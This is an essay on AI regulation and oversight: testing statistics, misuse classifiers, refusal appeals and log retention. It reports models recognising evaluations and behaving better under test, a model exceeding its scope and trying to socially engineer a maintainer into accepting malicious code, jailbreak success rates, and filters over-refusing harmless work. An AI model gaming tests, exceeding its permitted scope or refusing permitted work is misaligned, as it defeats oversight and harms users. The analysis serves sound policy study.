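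Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a *high-risk* AI system, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses borrowers, must complete a *conformity assessment* before putting it on the market. This checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does the assessment itself. A general chatbot isn't high-risk by default, but the same model falls under these rules if a bank uses it to decide who gets a loan.

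The European Commission's *Article 43* requires the provider to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The Commission's *Recital 128* explains that this means either a change that "may affect the compliance" of the system, such as new software architecture, or a change in its intended purpose.

No provider has had to do any of this yet. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

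### Changes that leave the weights alone

A car on the road has the same brakes as the one tested in the laboratory. A chatbot's answers depend on its weights, the provider's standing instructions, the documents and tools the system can use, and everything the user has typed so far. The provider can change most of these within hours without telling anyone.

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) imagine a chatbot that gives advice on creditworthiness. It passes its assessment at launch, with false statements in 4% of its answers to questions in its field. Three weeks later, the company rebuilds the *retrieval index*, the searchable store of documents the chatbot draws on, and the error rate rises to 9%. Paul and Nandy argue that nothing triggers a new assessment, because the model's weights haven't changed.

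That reading is debatable. The Act requires accuracy, so a change that more than doubles the errors may well "affect the compliance" of the system. But someone has to notice the 9% error rate first, and a three-week-old assessment won't show it.

Paul and Nandy propose, in part, treating the material around the model as a set of static artifacts. Software hashes the document store at the time of the assessment and compares the hash with those of later versions to detect any change. Other checks look for edited instructions, shifts in the answers over 24 hours and, once a month, new abilities. A minor signal triggers automatic tests within four hours, and a new ability triggers a full reassessment.

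A framework of 43 checks reproduced every finding of a manual expert audit, with about 75% less labour, when its developers tried it on two companies' systems. Two systems are a small sample, and a comparison with an expert audit can't reveal problems that the experts also missed. The method also requires access to the files. A company that rents a model through an API can hash its own documents, but not the weights on the provider's servers.

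### Ten thousand clean answers

Even if nothing changes, a test covers only a sample of the possible answers. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 10,000 prompts and gets no dangerous answers. If each answer has a probability p of being dangerous, and the tests are independent, the probability of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a result this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

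(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 10,000 tests the bound is 0.0003, or 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion. The true number could be zero, but the test can't establish that. To lower the bound to 1,000 in a billion, the tester would need three million clean answers, and a person or a program would have to judge every one.

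A test of 10,000 prompts can easily miss a rare fault. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 times on average, it will give about 10,000 dangerous answers in a billion. But a tester who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of seeing none (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905).

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, but repeats of the same prompt are not. If the tester sends 100 prompts 100 times each, and the model handles each prompt much the same way every time, the 10,000 answers give little more information than 100 tests. The bound is then about 3%, or 30 million dangerous answers in a billion.

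The test prompts must also resemble the ones people will send. Results from short questions in English are a poor guide to how a system will handle a long conversation in Greek, and even a perfect sample of ordinary use would leave out deliberate attacks. At a failure rate of 0.0003, a program that makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better because they learn from each refusal and tell others what worked. Once Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, the risk depended on how often that technique worked and who knew about it, not on the model's failure rate on ordinary prompts.

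### Models that recognise tests

In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software designed to recognise emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and may then behave better than it would with a customer. More tests of the same kind would only measure its test behaviour more precisely.

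GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report the company published with its new models in November. Mowshowitz (2026), who relays this warning in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects future Astra models to recognise tests every time unless OpenAI changes its approach.

That is a bold extrapolation, but GPT-6 Astra, the older model, was already hard to test. The news site Transformer reports that it mentioned being under evaluation much more often in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It also wrote down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so the true rate of evaluation awareness may be higher. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested the model early, concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment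 either way.

This is a serious problem for tests of a model's own conduct, such as whether it deceives users or breaks restrictions. It probably matters less for tests of a separate filter, which has to judge the same words whether a tester or a customer typed them.

Testers can also make it harder for a model to recognise a test by using real work. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The model produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Such tasks are much more like deployment than invented scenarios are, though OpenAI's internal work is hardly typical of what the public asks.

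### An audit of election questions

Outsiders can test public chatbots too. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) examined how Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini handled questions about the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They measured *active moderation*, in which a separate layer shows a fixed message instead of letting the chatbot answer. The code of Copilot's web page suggests that Microsoft added such a layer in May 2024. That month, the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur had reported that Copilot could help people produce propaganda.

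For Copilot, the team wrote 100 questions in English that a citizen might ask, half about each election. They translated these into nine other languages with Google Translate, and native speakers checked the translations. Software then sent each of the 1,000 questions twice, with the same browser settings and a Dutch internet address wherever possible. For ChatGPT and Gemini, the researchers typed 100 queries in five languages into the websites by hand.

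Gemini answered only 2% of the election prompts. ChatGPT blocked very few, and some of its answers were wrong. For example, one answer stated that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, although Belgium does.

Copilot's blocking rate depended heavily on the language. It blocked 93% of the English questions about the EU election but only 23% of the Greek ones. For the US election, the rates ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German. Someone who had tested Copilot only in English would have concluded that the filter nearly always worked. In a smaller test, the team changed only a keyword in each prompt, such as the name of the election. In Dutch, Copilot blocked 74% of prompts with American keywords and 39% of those with European ones.

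Three months later, the team retested 50 prompts about the EU election in four languages. Copilot now blocked 30% of them in English, down from 90% (93% in the main results), and 28% in Polish, down from 80%. Chance can't explain this, because the English rate fell by 60 percentage points and the standard error of the difference with 50 prompts is about 8. The team found the change by accident, and Microsoft had given little explanation of how it made such decisions.

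The comparison has some weaknesses. The original large test was automated, but the researchers ran the repeat test by hand. Two attempts per prompt are too few to show how often Copilot answers a question that it usually blocks. Running the study again now can't settle these points, because it would test today's Copilot.

A high blocking rate isn't necessarily good. The audit counted a blocked question as moderated even if the user only wanted to know when the polls opened, and many unblocked answers may have been accurate. Stanusch and colleagues prefer Gemini's strictness to ChatGPT's permissiveness because of the risk of misinformation. But Microsoft may have reduced the blocking because the filter was stopping too many harmless questions. Someone would have to check the answers to find out whether voters were better or worse off.

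### What the law requires someone to examine

Lawmakers have chosen different things to examine and different reasons to examine them again:

| Rules | Object of the examination | Reason for a new one |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The AI system | A substantial modification |
| EU Digital Services Act, very large services | The company's compliance with its duties | Another year has passed |
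| Illinois, large AI developers | The company's compliance, including with its own safety framework | Another year has passed |
| US rules for medical software | The device and a plan for changing it | A significant change outside the plan |

In addition to the conformity assessment, Article 72 of the AI Act, *Post-market monitoring by providers* (European Union, 2024), requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The bank in Paul and Nandy's example should therefore discover the rise from 4% to 9% through monitoring, whether or not the new index counts as a substantial modification. How soon it would do so depends on the monitoring plan, which the provider writes.

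The DSA requires very large platforms and search engines, which now include ChatGPT, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the company has a month to report how it will respond. Auditors can test the service, but they are judging whether the company met its duties, such as assessing risks to elections. A falling block rate like Copilot's could count against a company that had never considered the effect on voters.

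The two EU laws also overlap. Stanusch and colleagues point to a recital in the AI Act on models embedded in very large platforms and search engines. Under this recital, a company that follows the DSA's risk rules is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. The DSA audit may therefore matter more than the AI Act for a chatbot inside a search engine.

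### Annual audits in Illinois

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

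From 2028, such a company must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. An outside auditor then reports every year on whether the company has substantially complied with these requirements and on the quality of its internal controls.

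Auditors can do this work much as they usually do, because they examine documents, decisions and people instead of an unlimited number of answers. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must provide the unredacted versions of the documents it publishes, though it may forbid the auditor to copy them or take notes. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

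The main weakness is that the company writes the framework itself. The company also sets out how it will decide when a model has changed enough to need a new public safety report. It could pass the audit by carefully following a weak framework, so a clean audit report wouldn't establish that its chatbot's answers are safe. The Act also doesn't cover most everyday harms, such as bad medical advice to one person, or the risk from information that people can find in a similar form elsewhere.

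### Teddy bears and brain scans

Britain's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make safety rules for products, which it defines as tangible items. The rules can cover software inside such an item, so they could apply to a chatbot in a teddy bear but not to the same chatbot on a website. This limit makes sense for burns and electric shocks, but it is harder to defend for advice, whose quality doesn't depend on the device that delivers it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, but it concerns compensation after harm, not approval beforehand.

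The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adapted its approvals to software that changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a significant change to a medical device. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

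For a program that detects signs of a stroke in brain scans, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner and release the new version, as long as it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a set of scans that doctors have labelled. If the manufacturer wants the program to detect tumours as well, it will probably need a new authorisation.

The AI Act contains a similar exception. For systems that continue to learn after release, a change isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the original assessment.

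This approach suits a narrow task with known right answers. The FDA can approve the stroke program's plan because everyone agrees on what the program is for. The provider of a general chatbot could also promise to pass 5,000 tests before every update, which would catch some of the unannounced changes that an annual audit would miss. But users ask about divorces, tax returns and chest pains, and nobody has a labelled set of correct answers for all of that.

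### What tests before release can measure

Tests are good at finding common faults. If a model fails 5% of the time, 100 independent tests have a better than 99% chance of catching at least one failure. Tests can also reveal large differences between versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one test, while GPT-6 Astra never did. If OpenAI had run that test 100 times, the newer model's true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. That would still be far below 48%, provided the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

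OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Testing sometimes shows that a new version is worse. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. The change only partly solved the problem, but without the tests OpenAI might have learned of it from attackers.

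Testers with special access can also check each safeguard separately. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, the non-profit SecureBio tested its biological safeguards, including on a version without the separate classifiers that screen for biological misuse (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Without those classifiers, the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, whereas earlier models had refused them.

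SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test, and released the model on 17 November. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester using the public product would probably have missed the fault. In that case, OpenAI would have been relying on two barriers although it had little more than one for these requests.

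## Filtering requests and answers as they are produced

SecureBio's testers could examine each of OpenAI's barriers separately and wait for repairs. Once the public is using a model, the same barriers must handle every request within seconds, usually with no person involved. The provider can stop an answer mid-sentence.

### One question and four checks

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how vaccine manufacturers grow a live virus. The provider's software first runs the prompt through a classifier. Anthropic trains its classifiers from a *constitution*, a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed. For chemistry, the rules might allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model writes sample requests and answers for each rule, software translates and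 rewords them, and the classifier learns from the results. If the company changes a rule, it can generate new samples and retrain. This first check has only the prompt, which could lead to either a short history of the polio vaccine or a laboratory protocol.

If the prompt passes, the model may still refuse, because its training included examples of requests to refuse. It can consider the whole conversation, but it sees only what the user chose to type. In Anthropic's tests, the model refused only 14% of a set of attacks when it relied on training alone, without classifiers. Those attacks were attempts to get round its training, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary requests.

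A further classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_k)

where t₁ to t_k are the tokens so far and y = 1 means that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. The user can therefore read the text as it appears, but the provider can't take back words already on the screen. During one of Anthropic's tests, a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and a participant seemed to have beaten the filter because of it.

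Newer versions judge the prompt and the answer together. "Yes, that amount is enough" means nothing without the question.

The last check covers many requests from the same account. One question about vaccines is ordinary, but fifty related ones in a month may form a pattern. Anthropic lists retrospective analysis of misuse among its safeguards for Claude Fable 5. Such a review depends on stored conversations and usually comes too late to stop the first answers. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, a model that judges content against written policies, also sometimes runs separately from the conversation to avoid delays, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that compares companies' filters.

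None of these checks can establish why the user wants the information, and legitimate research can look dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A better classifier would not solve this, because the user's purpose may not be in the text. The provider also cannot follow what the user does with the answer.

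An AI provider can find out more about its users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes verification programmes through which organisations with beneficial projects in biology or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable. These programmes resemble DNA companies' customer checks and have the same limit, since a legitimate laboratory can still employ someone with bad intentions.

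### Why most flags are wrong

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. A second filter then examines everything the first one flagged. It also catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives, and it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. For 100 million requests, the result is:

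| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Flagged by the first filter | 950 | about 100,000 |
| Flagged by both filters | about 903 | about 1,000 |

After the first filter, the share of flags that are correct is

950 / (950 + 99,999) ≈ 0.9%

If the provider refused every request flagged by the first filter, it would turn away more than 100 harmless ones for each harmful one. About 47% of the requests still flagged after the second filter are harmful. If a person spent one minute on each flag, review would take nearly 1,700 hours with the first filter alone and about 32 hours with both.

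The second filter misses about 48 harmful requests that the first had caught. It also uses more computing power per request, but it checks only about 0.1% of the traffic. Even if it used 100 times as much per request as the first filter, it would add only about 10% to the total computing power used for filtering. A provider can recover some of the missed requests by making the first filter more sensitive, because a flag at that stage only leads to another check.

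*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on filters for Google's models, traces the idea to a 2001 method for recognising objects in pictures. A test that needed little computation discarded most of the candidates, and tests that needed more dealt with the rest.

The table overstates the gain from using two filters. Its figures are calculated as if a harmless request wrongly flagged by the first filter were no more likely than other harmless requests to be wrongly flagged by the second. In practice, two similar classifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

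### Anthropic's measurements

In the first of two tests, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to get past their filters and obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But that early version of the filters refused far too many harmless requests to be practical for ordinary use.

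They then built a more practical version and tested it automatically on 10,000 synthetic attacks. According to *Exstill*, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on Anthropic's own chat service rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. The impressive result against human attackers came from the earlier version, not the one with this tolerable refusal rate.

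A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computation needed for filtering with a *linear probe*. A model computes large sets of internal numbers for every token it writes. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to score harmfulness. Because the model has already computed the numbers, the probe adds little computation. For one open-weight model, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The score is a running average over recent tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

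In the final system, the probe checks everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier, whose score the software combines with the probe's. Cunningham and colleagues compared this with three earlier designs. They counted a *high-risk vulnerability* when one attack got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

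| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

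The clearest result is the lower cost. If the oldest system added about 23.7% to the cost of running a model, as the similar system did in 2025, the newest would add about 0.8%. That is consistent with the roughly 1% that *Exstill* attributes to Anthropic.

The improvement in security is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities turned up at random, the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%, so the newest system may have benefited from luck. People with enough skill and time can defeat filters, and experts outside the reward programme defeated the third system in the table. The graders were language models that compared each answer with a list of expected details, so the tests measured how much information came out, not whether anyone could have used it.

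Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their table shows a much smaller fall, from 0.073%, and both middle systems flagged less. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the filter ran alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Exstill* calls this figure a share of harmless queries, although it covers everything the filter flagged. At that rate, the filter would flag 50,000 of 100 million requests. If 1 request in 100,000 were harmful, as in the example above, at most 1,000 of those flags could be correct, so at least 98% would be wrong.

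That would inconvenience few people, since 99.95% of requests would pass, but it means a flag alone is very poor evidence against a user.

### Filters with a wide margin

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it deliberately set the filters to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. Many successful attacks then reach only material in the margin, which isn't dangerous. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and accepted many more wrong flags as a result.

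The filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because a session may contain dozens of requests and the filters covered more subjects. They blocked almost everything in biology. Anthropic calls the resulting switch to a less capable model a *fallback*.

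In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now usually get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional drug development. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use requests, but it didn't report what share of them the classifier misses. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the drop in fallbacks came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser threshold.

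Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests triggered the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The filters also hindered independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

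The next version allowed a cleaner comparison because Anthropic published side-by-side results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), Fable scored 5.1 points lower on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench because cybersecurity filters intervened in tasks unrelated to security.

Wide margins may not be enough for stronger models. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

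The pause hurts Anthropic, so it is fairly good evidence that the company takes the filters' weaknesses seriously. It also suggests that the filters' success with one model is weak evidence that they will be adequate for the next, since a leak from a more capable model can do more damage. But Anthropic set the standard, measured its own filters against it and will decide when they pass.

### A refusal without reasons

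When a social network in the EU removes a user's post, the Digital Services Act requires the company to give its reasons and disclose whether it used automated tools. On all but small platforms, the user can complain, and the company can't leave the decision entirely to software. The user can also go to an outside dispute body, and the platform must send its reasons to a public database. American law gives users fewer rights. Copyright law lets the person who posted an item contest its removal, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act contains no such procedure.

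These rights mostly concern content that users have posted, so they probably don't cover an answer that a chatbot declined to write. The European Commission's decision to label ChatGPT a search engine doesn't change this, because the complaint procedure applies to online platforms, not search engines. A user whose request is refused typically gets a polite sentence. If a separate classifier stopped the request, any explanation the model gives may be a guess, since the model didn't make the decision.

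Sometimes the user doesn't learn that a filter intervened. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards that limited its help with building advanced language models. Developers objected, and Anthropic made the safeguards visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). If the safeguards had stayed hidden, a developer who got a poor answer could have concluded that the model was bad at the task.

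In *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, Gahntz (2023) asked whether companies should report how often they reject prompts and why, as social networks do for posts. Such reports would show whether refusals were becoming more common or were concentrated on certain subjects, but they wouldn't help people who were refused an answer they needed.

### Inspection or censorship

A filter on a hosted model is the closest available equivalent to traditional inspection. It examines a particular answer before anyone can act on it, much as a DNA company examines an order before making the molecule. It doesn't require a list of known items, and it can work even if nobody stores the conversation. Outsiders can also test it, as US government researchers did with Fable's filters before the June export controls ended.

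Filters can also make a release possible. Anthropic argues that without its very broad biology filter, it would have had to delay Fable for weeks or months. A historian or a programmer was better off with a model that refused biology questions than with no model.

But an export official applies published law and an exporter can challenge the decision, whereas a provider writes its own rules, applies them in private and holds the only evidence of what happened. Critics call this censorship, and they have had cause for complaint. Gahntz recalls that the image generator Midjourney blocked the word "cervix" to prevent sexual pictures, which also blocked requests for medical illustrations of the cervix. ChatGPT would write a positive poem about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump.

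A company that declines to write a poem hasn't stopped anyone else from writing it, so "censorship" is often too strong a word. It fits better when a few companies with similar rules supply most of the capable models, or when a government has influenced the rules. The classifier that helped end the June export controls is an example, since a programmer it blocked had no official decision to appeal.

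The strength of the objection also depends on the subject. Few people would defend a right to detailed help with nerve agents, and a filter limited to such material removes little from public debate. The objection is stronger for politics, sex and medicine, where reasonable people disagree about the rules and a wrong refusal can deprive someone of information they need.

Providers could explain refusals and allow appeals while keeping their filters. A very detailed explanation would help people looking for gaps in the filter, but providers would reveal little by naming the general subject and disclosing that software made the decision. The number of appeals also looks manageable. If a filter refused 0.05% of 100 million requests and 1 in 100 of those users appealed, staff would have 500 cases to review. But they would have at most a prompt and a partial answer to examine, and only if the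 provider had kept them.

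## Keeping records of prompts and answers

A provider needs to store an exchange to hear an appeal against a refusal or find out why its chatbot gave someone dangerous advice. Storage restores most of what inspection needs, because a saved answer persists, is the same for everyone who opens it, and is held by a company subject to court orders. But an inspector sees the answer only after the user has, so a log comes too late to protect the first person harmed.

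### What a useful record contains

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how many painkillers he can safely take in a day, follows its advice and ends up in hospital. His family complains six weeks later. The provider can't just send the same prompt again, because the answer will probably differ and the company may have replaced the model. An investigator needs a record made at the time:

| Part of the record | Problem if it is missing |
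|---|---|
| Time | Nobody can show that the advice came before the overdose |
| Account | A reviewer can't connect this question with the man's earlier ones |
| Model version | Engineers test the current model and wrongly conclude that the fault never existed |
| Provider's standing instructions | An error the company wrote into them looks like the model's own |
| Prompt and attachments | Nobody knows whether the man mentioned his liver disease |
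| Answer | The family and the company can only argue about what the chatbot wrote |
| Filter verdicts | Nobody can tell whether the filter missed the answer or staff ignored its warning |
| Tool actions | A search, purchase or command that the model carried out leaves no trace |

If the chatbot searched the web, the record should also include the pages it read, since they may change later. Even a complete log covers only what passed through the provider's machines, so it can't show whether the man had already read the same advice elsewhere.

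Recording tool actions matters more as models do more than write text. In a test described in the AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a model exceeded its permitted scope while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, including by using social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Someone who read only the model's final answer could easily have missed this.

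### Storage is cheap and reading is expensive

Suppose a service gives a billion answers a day, and each takes up 4 kilobytes, or roughly 700 words of plain text:

10^9 × 4 × 10^3 bytes = 4 × 10^12 bytes = 4 terabytes

One large hard drive can hold that. Prompts, instructions, tool records and backup copies might make the total ten times as large, or 14,600 terabytes a year. At an assumed $50 a terabyte, the drives would cost about $730,000, which is trivial for a company of that size. Storage is not the obstacle to keeping text, though pictures and video would need far more space.

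If a person spent one minute reading each answer, a single day's output would take 16.7 million hours, or more than two million people working eight-hour shifts. Software therefore has to select what people read. At the 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic measured for one of its models, reviewers would receive 500,000 exchanges a day, which would take about 1,000 people to read at the same pace.

Most of those flags would be wrong, so reviewers would mostly read harmless conversations about strangers' illnesses, marriages and unfinished novels. This would intrude on people's privacy even if every reviewer behaved well.

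### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the systems' operation. It sets minimum contents for the logs only for remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for a wanted face in camera footage. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

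For other high-risk systems, the Act doesn't say whether "events" means whole conversations. A bank might satisfy it by logging scores and errors.

Under Article 19 of the European Union's AI Act, providers must keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise (*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon's copy of the text). Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Like the conformity assessments, these duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

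An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk, so even then these articles don't require logs of its use. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that postponed the rules, partly fills the gap. It lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, order a company to retain any data needed to check its compliance, though an order can't recover conversations the company has already deleted. The power covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT appears to fall into both categories.

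American states have concentrated on incident reporting. According to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require them to report within 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027. California's deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

These laws target catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people, and models that escape their developers' control, so the painkiller case would not qualify. The reporting deadlines also don't require companies to keep ordinary conversations for any set period. A developer that discovers an incident after deleting the logs can meet the deadline but have very little information to include in its report.

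### What providers keep

Without a general duty to keep records, companies set their own retention policies, which differ widely. OpenAI normally deletes a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. In August 2025, Anthropic extended retention to five years for consumers who let it train models on their chats, and kept a 30-day period for those who refused. Its terms at the time also allowed it to keep flagged exchanges for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. Google's Gemini app at that time deleted activity after 18 months by default, but kept conversations for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them.

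The five-year retention period was tied to training, so Anthropic could keep an exchange for years because it was useful for building the next model, yet delete a more dangerous one because the user had opted out. Its separate rule for flagged exchanges makes more sense as a safety measure.

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider stores nothing, so any record has to come from the customer. That can work well for a customer such as a hospital, which may have good reasons to keep patients' questions off OpenAI's servers and in its own files, where medical confidentiality already applies. The arrangement is much weaker if the customer is the one misusing the model.

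### The precedent in securities law

US securities firms have long had to save conversations that would otherwise disappear. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep the business letters, emails and texts they send and receive for at least three years.

The rule does not cover most telephone calls, but FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, has a stricter one for firms that hire many people from disciplined competitors. These firms must record all calls between their brokers and customers. A firm with 20 or more brokers generally meets the threshold when at least one in five came from disciplined competitors. The EU goes further and requires investment firms to record calls about client orders and keep the recordings for five years.

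The SEC punishes firms for missing records even if it can't prove that the records contained anything improper. Otherwise, a firm with something to hide would benefit from keeping bad records. In December 2021, JPMorgan's securities business admitted that staff had discussed work on WhatsApp and other personal channels, and paid the SEC $125 million. Sixteen more firms paid a combined $1.1 billion or more the following September.

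Firms don't read everything they save. They usually search for suspicious phrases, such as a promise of guaranteed returns, and review samples. An AI provider could check its saved prompts and answers the same way.

The broker precedent is a good argument for keeping records when a chatbot gives investment advice or sorts job applications, but a poor argument for storing every private conversation. Brokers expect supervision because they are at work and handling other people's money. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump in their breast doesn't expect to be supervised.

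### The New York Times case

Courts can also require a company to keep records for a particular dispute. On 13 May 2025, in the copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Wang, 2025). The order applied even if a user had asked for a conversation to be deleted or privacy law might require its deletion.

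Wang wanted to protect the evidence from bias. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), the court reasoned that even transient data can be critical to whether the surviving records are representative. For example, if users delete one conversation in ten, and ChatGPT copies a news article in 1% of the conversations they keep and 5% of those they delete, the true rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. The surviving conversations alone would give a rate of 1%, which is too low by almost a third.

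OpenAI objected that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users without evidence to justify it. In its June 2025 court filing, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, the company complained that it had to abandon its commitment to let users control whether it kept their conversations. The objection is strong because people had deleted chats on the understanding that the text would soon be gone, and almost none of them had anything to do with the lawsuit.

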